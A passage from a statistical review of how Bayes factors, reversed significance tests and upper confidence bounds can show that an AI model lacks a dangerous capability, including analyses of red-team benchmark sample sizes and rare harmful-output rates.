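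The two methods disagree because only the Bayes factor accounts for the alternative's poor fit. A very wide prior therefore favors the hypothesis of no effect, because it puts more weight on effects that the data rule out. By widening the prior, an analyst can make the evidence for no effect as strong as they like. Robert treats the paradox partly as a warning against "improper" priors, which are so wide that their total weight is infinite.

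*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions replacing the exact zero with an interval as a way around the paradox. For capability tests, this again means testing whether an effect is below a threshold. This would matter most in a large comparison study that found a small uplift. If the alternative hypothesis assumed large uplifts, the Bayes factor could favour no uplift even though the data pointed to a small one, which could still be dangerous if very many people used the model.

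### Evidence for and against the same hypothesis

Smithson's main objection is that a large Bayes factor for the null hypothesis can coexist with strong evidence against it. In his example, a process with two outcomes produces one of them 524 times in 985 trials (53.2 per cent). The null hypothesis is that the long-run rate is exactly 50 per cent, and the alternative puts a uniform prior on all rates. The Bayes factor is 3.3 in favour of the null.

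However, if the rival is any single rate between 51.1 and 55.3 per cent, the data favour the rival by a factor of more than 3. The best of these rates, 53.2 per cent, predicts the data about 7.5 times as well as the null. The first comparison favours the null only because the uniform prior spreads its weight from 0 to 100 per cent, and nearly all of those rates predict the data very poorly.

Smithson finds that these conflicts would occur in about 13 per cent of studies testing whether an average is zero, even if the true average were exactly zero. That figure assumes 5,000 observations per study and a Bayes factor of 3 as the standard for evidence. The share rises slightly with larger samples, towards 14 per cent. With a standard of 10, it levels off at about 3 per cent.

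Smithson concludes that Bayes factors cannot "prove" a point hypothesis and that a comparison with a vague alternative may be of little use on its own. This conclusion is too strong when a model fails all 20 attempts. No specific alternative can then beat *p* = 0, because a success rate of zero predicts 20 failures better than any other rate does.

Once the model has some successes, the same data can favour absence over one alternative hypothesis and count against it when compared with another. Suppose the model succeeds in two of the 20 trials, which is 10 per cent and twice the threshold. With uniform priors on each side of the threshold, the Bayes factor still favours absence (*p* < 5%) by 1.8 to 1. But the result is 3.5 times as probable under a success rate of exactly 10 per cent as under the absence hypothesis. Evaluators who reported only the first comparison would be presenting a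 success rate above the threshold as weak evidence of absence, so any claim that the data support absence has to name the alternative.

Smithson suggests a stricter rule for accepting a null hypothesis. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a small range around the null value that they would treat as equivalent to it in practice. They then find every value that the data support by at least a chosen factor compared with the average over the prior. They accept the null only if all those values fall within the range. In a capability test, the range would run from zero to the threshold.

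### Whether default priors favour no effect

Statistical software usually supplies a default prior, and many researchers keep it. *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (Simonsohn, 2015) argues that, with the usual default in psychology, the test effectively compares no effect with a fairly big one. If the true effect is small, the test tends to favor no effect.

Simonsohn simulated studies that all had 50 per cent power. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The default test wrongly supported no effect about 5 per cent of the time when the true effect was 0.64, and five times as often when it was 0.28. Smaller effects need larger samples to keep the same power, so the simulation recreates the conditions of Lindley's paradox.

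In an experiment on Facebook, seeing pictures of friends who had voted increased voting by 0.39 per cent. The p-value was 0.02, but the default Bayes factor was 35 in favour of no effect.

Klauer and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the default prior, a Cauchy distribution, which has much more weight far from its centre than a bell curve. At one common setting, the prior puts a 10.5 per cent probability on effects larger than six standard deviations, which are almost unheard of in psychology. Realistic data are very improbable under such effects, so including them lowers the marginal likelihood of the alternative and raises the Bayes factor for no effect.

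Advocates reply that researchers can change the default, and papers introducing it recommend using relevant knowledge where possible, but many researchers still use the default. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, looked at the ten most recent empirical papers mentioning Bayes factors in one leading psychology journal, and all ten used a default.

Simonsohn re-analysed three of these papers. One had 16 participants and reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 for no effect. But its confidence interval ran from −0.32 to +0.67 standard deviations, and the data were 1.3 times as probable under a small effect of 0.2 as under no effect. Another paper tested whether children repay a gift of a sticker. Its Bayes factor for no effect was about 5, but its confidence interval excluded all but small effects. Readers who saw only the Bayes factors could not have told which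 study was informative, and p-values have the same failing.

*Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* examines four kinds of Bayes factor and finds that the recommended defaults usually bias the result, sometimes towards no effect and sometimes away from it. In a clean capability test, though, the uniform prior overstates the evidence that the capability is absent, because it implies that more dangerous models would succeed in most of their trials than a developer has reason to expect.

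Klauer and colleagues propose replacing the Cauchy prior with priors that peak at an effect size the researcher chooses in advance and give little weight to very large effects. One of their two families also gives no weight to an effect of exactly zero. A comparable prior for success rates is Beta(2, 20), which gives no weight to a rate of zero and peaks at 5 per cent. With this prior, 20 failures in 20 attempts give a Bayes factor of 3.9 in favour of *p* = 0, compared with 21 under a uniform prior.

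### The case for sensitivity

Some defenders of Bayes factors regard sensitivity to the prior as a strength. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* argues that a psychological theory often implies something about the sizes of its quantities. The prior states those implications, so it is part of the theory, and a good measure of evidence should change when the theory changes. The hypothesis that a model can help a few novices differs from the hypothesis that it can help nearly all of them, so the two should not receive the same Bayes factor.

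If a prior is part of a hypothesis, data can test the prior. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a post by Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, uses an experiment that Emily Rosa designed to test practitioners of "therapeutic touch", who say they can feel a human energy field. Each practitioner put both hands through a screen and guessed which one Rosa was holding her own hand over. Fifteen practitioners made 150 guesses and got 70 right, slightly fewer than the 75 expected by chance.

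Gronau and Wagenmakers compared pure chance with three versions of the claim that the practitioners had an ability. Chance predicted the data 7.1 times as well as a uniform prior over all success rates, 5.0 times as well as a prior concentrated on rates a little above 50 per cent, and 26.2 times as well as one concentrated on rates around 75 per cent. Dividing the third factor by the second shows that the prior just above 50 per cent predicted the data 5.3 times as well as the one around 75 per cent.

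Christian Robert has argued against comparing priors in this way, partly because the Bayes factor between two spread-out priors approaches a limit as researchers collect more data. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept the mathematics but say they only want to see which prior predicted best. They agree that using the data to pick a prior and then analysing the same data with it would count the data twice.

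Comparing priors this way is less helpful when the result is clean, because a clean result always favours the prior that describes a weaker capability. Twenty failures favour Beta(1, 9) over the uniform prior by 6.5 to 1, and Beta(1, 99) over Beta(1, 9) by 2.7 to 1. The best fit is a success rate of zero, which is no longer a danger hypothesis. The description of a dangerous model therefore has to come from the threshold and the performance of other models, not from the tested model's data.

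Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* gives another reason to accept that Bayes factors depend on the prior. This dependence makes them come out the same whether researchers analyse the data all at once or in batches. With a uniform prior, the first ten of the 20 failures give a factor of 11. They also update the prior under the danger hypothesis to Beta(1, 11), since a dangerous model that has failed ten times probably has a low success rate. With that prior, the next ten failures give a factor of only about 1.9. Multiplying the two factors gives 21, the same as analysing all 20 failures at once. An evaluator who reused the uniform prior for the second batch would get 11 × 11, or 121, and greatly overstate the evidence.

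These arguments show that a Bayes factor should depend on the prior, but not which prior to use. A psychologist may have a theory that predicts the size of an effect, but evaluators of a new AI model seldom have one that predicts how often the model would succeed at a task if it were dangerous.

### Reporting the whole curve

Evaluators who cannot defend a single prior can report the Bayes factor for many. This is easy to calculate for the Beta(1, *b*) family. After 20 failures, the factor for *p* = 0 is above 10 only if dangerous models are expected to succeed in more than 31 per cent of trials on average, and above 3 only if they are expected to succeed in more than 9 per cent. The evidence is therefore weak for a reader who expects a success rate below 9 per cent.

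Plotting the Bayes factor against single success rates is even simpler. The factor is 1.2 against a rate of 1 per cent, 2.8 against 5 per cent, 8.2 against 10 per cent and 87 against 20 per cent.

Simonsohn (2019), in *Hyp-Chart, the Missing Link Between P-values and Bayes Factors*, recommends a graph that shows how well the data fit the null hypothesis compared with each possible alternative. An ordinary Bayes factor averages the values on this graph, weighting each alternative by its prior probability. Simonsohn, who does not use Bayes factors in research, thinks this average discards information readers need.

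Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde, who advocate Bayes factors, propose that researchers report a similar graph in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests* (2023). Their Bayes factor function shows how the Bayes factor changes with the effect size at which the prior peaks. In one example, the average of 100 observations is two standard errors from zero. The evidence for an effect is strongest, at 2.9 to 1, when the prior peaks at an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. When the prior peaks beyond 0.4, the data favour no effect, and beyond 0.8 they do so by more than 5 to 1.

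The curve can show evidence against small or larger effects that a single Bayes factor misses. Johnson and colleagues re-examined data from 707 patients on whether the site of a stomach cancer is related to blood type. The p-value was 0.049, and three earlier analyses had each produced a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of a relationship. The curve also peaks at about 3, but only for a tiny effect. The data favour no relationship over even a conventionally small effect by more than 400 to 1. The study would therefore be very reassuring to a reader who wanted to rule out small or larger effects, even though all three earlier factors favoured a relationship.

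*On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a non-significant result, in which the average of 100 observations was one standard error from zero. The data favour no effect by more than 20 to 1 over priors that peak at effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation. For priors that peak close to zero, the Bayes factor approaches 1 because the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions. This happens with any data, so no test can distinguish a sufficiently small effect from none.

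A curve still depends on which family of priors is chosen. Datta and colleagues show that this choice affects how strongly the data favour a true hypothesis, and they warn that graphs with more than one adjustable feature of the prior can be hard to interpret. Someone also has to decide which part of the curve matters, and in capability testing the threshold identifies that part. A developer that published the curve for the model's 20 failures would show readers both the factor of 87 against a success rate of 20 per cent and the factor of 2.8 at the rate where its own policy applies.

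### Whether the software gets the number right

All the Bayes factors for the 20 failures come from exact formulas. Comparison studies often need a statistical model that allows for differences in people's skill and in task difficulty, and such a model usually has no exact formula for the marginal likelihood. Software approximates it by random sampling, and the approximation could be wrong even if everyone agreed on the hypotheses and priors.

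Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, checked two widely used software packages on three common designs for psychology experiments. In each simulation, they picked one of two hypotheses at random, with known probabilities, and generated data from it. They then used the software to calculate the Bayes factor and converted it into a probability for each hypothesis. If the software is accurate, these probabilities should match the original ones on average over many simulations. Hypotheses given a probability of 70 per cent should also be true about 70 per cent of the time.

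The Bayes factors were generally accurate when the software gave no warning. The results for one effect, however, were unclear until Schad and Modrák increased the number of simulations from 200 to 1,000. When the software warned that its estimate might be unusually variable, the factors were noisy and biased. These warnings appeared in 3 per cent of simulations for one design, 20 per cent for another and 37 per cent for the most complex. Taking four times as many random samples reduced the rate for the most complex design only to 32.5 per cent.

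The flagged results overstated the evidence for an effect when most of the simulated datasets contained none, and understated it when most contained one. In a capability test, understating the evidence could make a dangerous model look safe. Schad and Modrák advise researchers not to rely on a flagged Bayes factor, and to try restating the statistical model or using another method. They tested only a few designs, priors and settings, so they also recommend running the same kind of simulation for a new analysis before trusting its result.

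## How much evidence a clean result can carry

Twenty failures in 20 trials are weak evidence against a success rate of 5 per cent, so the evaluators might want to run more trials. How much more trials would strengthen the evidence depends on the danger hypothesis.

### Growth with the number of trials

With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the Bayes factor for *p* = 0 after a long run of *n* failures is roughly proportional to *n*ᵃ. Under the uniform prior (*a* = 1), the factor grows in proportion to *n*. Under the Jeffreys prior (*a* = ½), it grows as the square root of *n*, so doubling it takes four times as many trials.

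A model is likely to fail *n* times in a row only if its success rate is below about 1/*n*. A dangerous model that failed 100 times in a row, for example, would probably have a success rate below about 1 per cent. The marginal likelihood therefore depends on how much weight the prior puts below 1/*n*, and for a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior that weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵃ.

If the danger hypothesis excludes success rates near zero, the Bayes factor grows exponentially with the number of failures. Against a success rate of exactly 5 per cent, each failure multiplies the factor by about 1.05, however many came before it. With the uniform prior, the 21st failure also multiplies it by about 1.05, but the 201st multiplies it by only 1.005.

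| Failures in a row | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Beta(2, 20) | Exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 21 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 25 | 201 | 116 | 28,500 |
| 2,000 | 79 | 2,001 | 9,720 | about 4 × 10⁴⁴ |

The Bayes factor that grows fastest starts out smallest and does not exceed the uniform prior's until the 88th failure. Datta and colleagues warn in *On Bayes factor functions* that long-run growth rates can mislead in finite samples, as they would in an evaluation with 20 trials.

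Testing *p* < 5% instead of *p* = 0 also matters more in longer runs, because a model with a 1 per cent success rate has only a 13 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row. Two successes in 200 trials rule out *p* = 0, but with uniform priors on each side of the 5 per cent threshold, they still give a factor of about 8,500 in favour of *p* < 5%.

### Why evidence for a true null builds slowly

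Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, report that in Bayesian tests with ordinary priors, evidence against a false null hypothesis grows exponentially with the sample size, while evidence for a true null grows more slowly than the sample size. They conclude that these tests often cannot provide strong evidence for a true null even when the sample is moderately large.

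*The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (Consonni, Forster and La Rocca, 2013) states that when a null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor in its favor usually grows with the square root of the sample size, if the hypotheses differ in one unknown quantity. For example, 50 heads in 100 tosses is the strongest evidence that 100 tosses can give for a fair coin, but the Bayes factor for fairness against a uniform prior is only 8. With 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is only 80. By contrast, 75 heads in 100 tosses give a factor of about 52,000 against fairness.

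A clean result is stronger evidence than this because a success rate of zero is at the edge of the possible range. The proportion of heads in *n* flips of a fair coin typically differs from 50 per cent by about 1/√*n*, so all rates within about that distance of 50 per cent fit the data well. A model that can never succeed produces no such variation, and after *n* attempts only success rates within about 1/*n* of zero remain plausible.

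Comparison studies lack this advantage because measured uplift can vary by chance above or below zero. With an ordinary prior, doubling the Bayes factor in favor of no uplift takes roughly four times as many participants.

### Priors that exclude the null value

Evidence for a true null builds faster if the alternative hypothesis is clearly separate from it. Johnson (2013), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests*, imagines a trial in which a drug is added to a treatment that works for 25 per cent of patients, and seven of 30 patients respond. If the alternative is that the drug raises the response rate to 40 per cent, the data favour no improvement by 6.3 to 1. With 14 responses among 60 patients, the Bayes factor would be 40. If the alternative were instead a uniform prior over all response rates, the factor would be 5.2 for the smaller trial and only 7.1 for the larger one.

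Johnson and Rossell's remedy is to use non-local priors, which do not require a single alternative value. Like Beta(2, 20) when the null is *p* = 0, these priors give no weight to the null value and very little to values close to it.

One type of non-local prior, the moment prior, multiplies an ordinary prior by a power of the distance from the null value. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, find that with the simplest version, the Bayes factor in favor of a true null typically grows as *n*^1.5 in common tests, rather than *n*^0.5. Inverse-moment priors fall to zero even faster near the null, and with them the evidence for a true null grows exponentially in the square root of *n*. Evidence against a false null still grows exponentially in *n*, so these priors reduce the imbalance but don't remove it.

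According to *Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose*, clinical trials designed with ordinary priors cannot stop early in favour of a true null, but non-local priors can solve this problem.

A moment prior can greatly exaggerate the evidence from a small sample, because it moves weight towards large effects. Consonni and colleagues found that it "unduly favored" the null hypothesis in an example with 12 observations. The problem is severe for a capability test with no successes. Multiplying a uniform prior on the success rate *p* by *p*² gives Beta(3, 1), under which dangerous models succeed in 75 per cent of trials on average. Twenty failures in 20 trials then give a Bayes factor of 1,771, compared with 21 under the uniform prior.

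Consonni and colleagues correct for this by updating the prior with a few imaginary observations, generated under the null, before using the real data. They recommend eight observations for the simplest moment prior on a success rate. If the null is *p* = 0, all eight imaginary trials fail, which lowers the average success rate under the danger hypothesis to 25 per cent and the Bayes factor for the 20 real failures to 27.

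Non-local priors also make small effects harder to detect. In simulations from Salomond's *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013), a test with a non-local prior tended to favour no effect even when the true effect was large enough for an ordinary Bayes factor to detect. When the effect was even smaller, the ordinary Bayes factor did not clearly detect it either.

In a capability test, a small effect is a weak capability, so a non-local prior includes a judgement about which weak capabilities matter. A developer with a threshold can make that judgement explicit by restricting the danger hypothesis to rates at or above the threshold. This also makes the evidence from a clean result grow exponentially with the number of trials. Salomond similarly proposes fixing a distance from the null and testing whether the true value lies beyond it.

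### The most a clean result can shift the odds

Kaur's paper on red-team evaluations asks how much a clean result can show when even the safer hypothesis allows some harmful responses. Kaur compares an elevated rate of harmful responses, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable rate, *p*ₛ, which is a fixed fraction *r* of it. The main examples use *r* = ½, because safety reports often claim a 50 per cent reduction. If a model gives no harmful responses to *n* independent prompts, the ratio of the two probabilities is

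Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The numerator of Λ₀ is the likelihood under the elevated rate, so a smaller ratio is more reassuring, and 1/Λ₀ is the Bayes factor in favour of the acceptable rate. For 520 clean prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1 per cent and an acceptable rate of 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, which gives a Bayes factor of only 1.3. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same prompts give a factor of about 14.

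Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result favours the acceptable rate at least as strongly as any other result, so it sets the ceiling in that direction. Rescoring or combining the same responses cannot raise that ceiling.

Solving the formula for *n* shows that a *k*-fold shift takes about ln *k* / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)] clean prompts, so the number needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate.

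| Elevated harm rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is below this limit.

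These numbers are large partly because the two hypotheses are so similar. If the safer hypothesis were a rate of zero, a tenfold shift against a 1 per cent rate would take 230 clean prompts instead of 458. The evaluators in the running example, who compare zero with 5 per cent, would need 45 clean trials.

A better test method can provide the same evidence with much less testing. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would draw a harmful response from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then shift the odds ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at the 0.1 per cent rate. If the figures were 90 and 85 per cent, a failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur's percentages are illustrative; real ones would have to come from trying the method on models with known capabilities.

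### When a clean result outweighs a harmful response

If the model gives exactly one harmful response to *n* prompts, Kaur's ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (1/*r*)[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹

If a model gives one harmful response to 520 prompts, the Bayes factor is 1.54 in favour of an elevated harm rate of 0.1 per cent over an acceptable rate of 0.05 per cent. A clean result would favour the acceptable rate by only 1.3, so the single harmful response is stronger evidence. As the two rates fall, with the elevated rate still twice the acceptable one, the Bayes factor for a clean result approaches 1, which is no evidence either way. The Bayes factor for one harmful response approaches 2, the ratio of the two rates.

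The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13 per cent. Above that rate, a clean result is the stronger of the two, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether.

Kaur's own formula shows that the comparison is less favourable to benchmarks than it seems. When the elevated rate is above about 0.27 per cent, a single harmful response is evidence for the acceptable rate. For example, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses at an elevated rate of 1 per cent, and between two and three at an acceptable rate of 0.5 per cent. One harmful response is fewer than either rate predicts, and it favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. A single harmful response therefore counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

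### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. If a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent. Seven of the eight suites are large enough. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, a suite needs nearly 3,000 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. A model that responds harmfully at this lower rate would get a clean result 59 per cent of the time on AdvBench's 520 prompts and 73 per cent of the time on StrongREJECT's 313.

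Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. If one model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts and the other to 0.5 per cent, the suites' power to detect the difference ranges from 15 to 59 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the rates are 8 and 4 per cent, half of the suites reach 80 per cent power.

Kaur's audit assumed the same harm rates for every suite, based on published estimates, and did not measure how often any model responds harmfully. The results therefore differ between suites only because the suites have different numbers of prompts. Kaur's main conclusion is that the suites are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones. Kaur describes the assumed rates as "defensible rather than authoritative" but expects this conclusion to hold across the plausible range.

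AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. None of them tests whether a model could carry out a dangerous task if it tried. A highly capable model could refuse every request in AdvBench, and that clean result would be evidence about its willingness to help, not its ability. Kaur's formulas apply equally well to capability tests, but the assumed harm rates do not.

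### Rates too low to sample

Even a very low rate of harmful responses can matter when a model has many users. A model that receives a million queries a day and has a harm rate of one in a million would produce about one harmful response a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

Researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent. An automated grader judged the responses, so some of the increase could come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged an average of one safe response in 10,000 would flag about 63 per cent of the requests at least once, even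 if every response were safe.

Researchers can easily mistake a zero from too small a sample for a real absence. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models behave when their tools fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, from 0.1 down to 0.01 per cent, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. Each set had only 50 trials, so even at 0.1 per cent it had a 95 per cent chance of containing none. In a graph of the combined results, these zeros would have looked just like the sudden change in the models' behaviour that the study had predicted.

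*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weight each response by how much more or less probable it is under the original model than under the altered one. This matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

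Kaur considers it an important open question whether better methods can avoid the steep rise in sample size as harms become rarer. Importance sampling is promising for tests for harmful responses, because developers can produce versions of a model that refuse less. It may help less with capability tests, because evaluators would need a version that succeeds more often at the dangerous task, and they may not know how to make one.

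### Related prompts and the effective sample

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but evaluators often write many versions of the same prompt or give a model several attempts at each task. A model that fails one version or attempt will probably fail the others too, so the extra failures add less evidence than the same number of failures on unrelated tasks.

The design effect measures this loss. If each group contains *m* related trials, it is approximately

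design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If *ρ* = 0, every trial counts in full, and if *ρ* = 1, each group counts as one trial.

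Suppose the evaluators' 20 trials were five attempts at each of four tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The design effect is 3, and the effective sample size is fewer than seven trials. Kaur considers using this number in the usual formulas a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between tasks. With the beta-binomial, an AI model with an average success rate of 5 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of failing all 20 trials, compared with 36 per cent if the trials were independent. The Bayes factor for *p* = 0 against that rate falls from 2.8 to 1.6.

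Correlations in real benchmarks can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average correlation of 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so roughly 5,200 questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones.

More attempts at the same tasks add only limited evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that the effective sample size from repeating one item cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, unlimited attempts at the evaluators' four tasks would be worth at most eight independent trials. This limit applies to conclusions about dangerous tasks in general. If the evaluators cared only about those four tasks, each new attempt would still improve their estimate of the model's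 success rate on that task.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the variation in scores to adjust for correlation between related questions. When a model fails every trial, the scores do not vary, so the standard error is zero and the data contain no information about the correlation. Evaluators would have to estimate it from other models that sometimes succeed at the same tasks.

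## Significance tests that can show absence

One argument for Bayes factors is that significance tests cannot quantify evidence in favour of a null hypothesis (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019, *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*). This is a problem if the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. But evaluators can instead use the null hypothesis that the model has the capability, and a significant result is then evidence that it does not.

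### Reversing the null hypothesis

In a reversed test, the null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, *p* ≥ *p*₀. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few successes, or fewer, if the model were exactly at the threshold. More capable models would be even less likely to do so badly, so rejecting the threshold rate also rejects every higher rate. For a clean result,

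p-value = (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ

With a success-rate threshold of 5 per cent, 20 failures in 20 trials give a p-value of 0.36, which is far from significant. The p-value first drops below 0.05 at the 59th failure in a row. With a threshold of 1 per cent, this takes 299 failures in a row, as in Kaur's audit.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use tests of this kind to assess claims that a model lacks a capability. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Too few trials can cause this. With 20 trials and a 5 per cent threshold, the reversed test has no power, because even a model that can never succeed gets a p-value of 0.36.

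A test that requires zero successes can also fail safe models. A model with a success rate of 1 per cent, far below the threshold, has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials and so failing the test. Evaluators can plan for this by running more trials and allowing one or two successes.

| Planned trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate passes |
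|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

Under each plan, a model whose success rate is at or above the threshold has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and this limit doesn't depend on a prior. By contrast, a rule that required a Bayes factor of 21 from a uniform prior, which looks like strong evidence, would pass a model at the threshold 36 per cent of the time.

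### When the p-value and the Bayes factor match

The p-value for 20 failures is 0.95²⁰, and the Bayes factor for *p* = 0 against a success rate of exactly 5 per cent is 1/0.95²⁰, or 2.8. When every attempt fails, the two are always reciprocals. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 is therefore the same as requiring a Bayes factor above 20.

The match is exact only for clean results tested against *p* = 0. A p-value normally adds up the probabilities of the observed result and all more extreme ones, but no result is more extreme than zero successes. A Bayes factor normally divides a probability smaller than 1 by the threshold model's likelihood, but here the numerator is 1 because a model that can never succeed is certain to fail every trial. Both calculations therefore depend only on the probability that a model at the threshold fails *n* times in a row.

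The p-value and the Bayes factor no longer match if one of the 20 trials succeeds. The p-value rises to 0.74, while the Bayes factor for *p* = 0 falls to zero. They also don't match under a different absence hypothesis. If a safe model is defined as one with a success rate of 1 per cent, 20 failures in 20 trials give a Bayes factor of 2.3 instead of 2.8.

In most tests, a p-value of 0.05 is much weaker evidence than a Bayes factor of 20. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, cites a result that, in tests of an exact null hypothesis, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5 against the null over a broad class of alternatives, and a p-value of 0.005 to at most about 14. A clean capability test gives stronger evidence at the same p-value because the absence hypothesis predicts the result perfectly.

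### Upper bounds on the success rate

Evaluators who do not want to commit to one threshold can report an upper confidence bound, which is the highest success rate that the reversed test does not reject. If they accept an error rate of *α*, the exact bound after a clean result is

upper bound = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this formula alongside the reversed test. For 20 failures and an error rate of 5 per cent, the bound is 13.9 per cent, so the evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in less than about 14 per cent of trials. Confidence here means that the method gives a bound below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 14 per cent.

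Whether an upper bound is low enough depends on what it is used for. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, checked how often its evaluator reported a signal where there should have been none. It found no false signals in 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the rate of false signals. The paper had set a tolerance of 20 per cent in advance, so the evaluator passed. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it would have failed on the same data. The paper describes its safety result as "an upper bound, not a zero count", and says the bound does not cover kinds of component it did not sample.

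The "rule of three" is a quick approximation that puts the 95 per cent upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule gives 15 per cent for 20 trials, slightly above the exact bound, and 3 per cent for 100 trials, which is almost exact. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound for zero events in 1983.

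A Bayesian estimate gives nearly the same answer here. With a uniform prior, after 20 failures there is a 95 per cent probability that the success rate is below 13.3 per cent. This is the exact bound for 21 failures, so the prior has the same effect as one extra failure.

### Which intervals work in small evaluations

Many AI evaluations report error bars based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this for small benchmarks. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate is

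√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed rate. If the model fails every trial, *p̂* is zero and so is the standard error. The formula then implies that the success rate is certainly zero, even after three trials.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same flaw, since resampling 20 failures can only produce more failures. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the common methods give these 95 per cent intervals:

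| Method | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 0 to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0% |
| Wilson | 0 to 16.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1 to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0 to 16.8% |

These intervals are two-sided, so their upper ends are higher than the one-sided bound of 13.9 per cent. The Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end, so it excludes zero. Evaluators who care only about an upper limit should use a one-sided bound.

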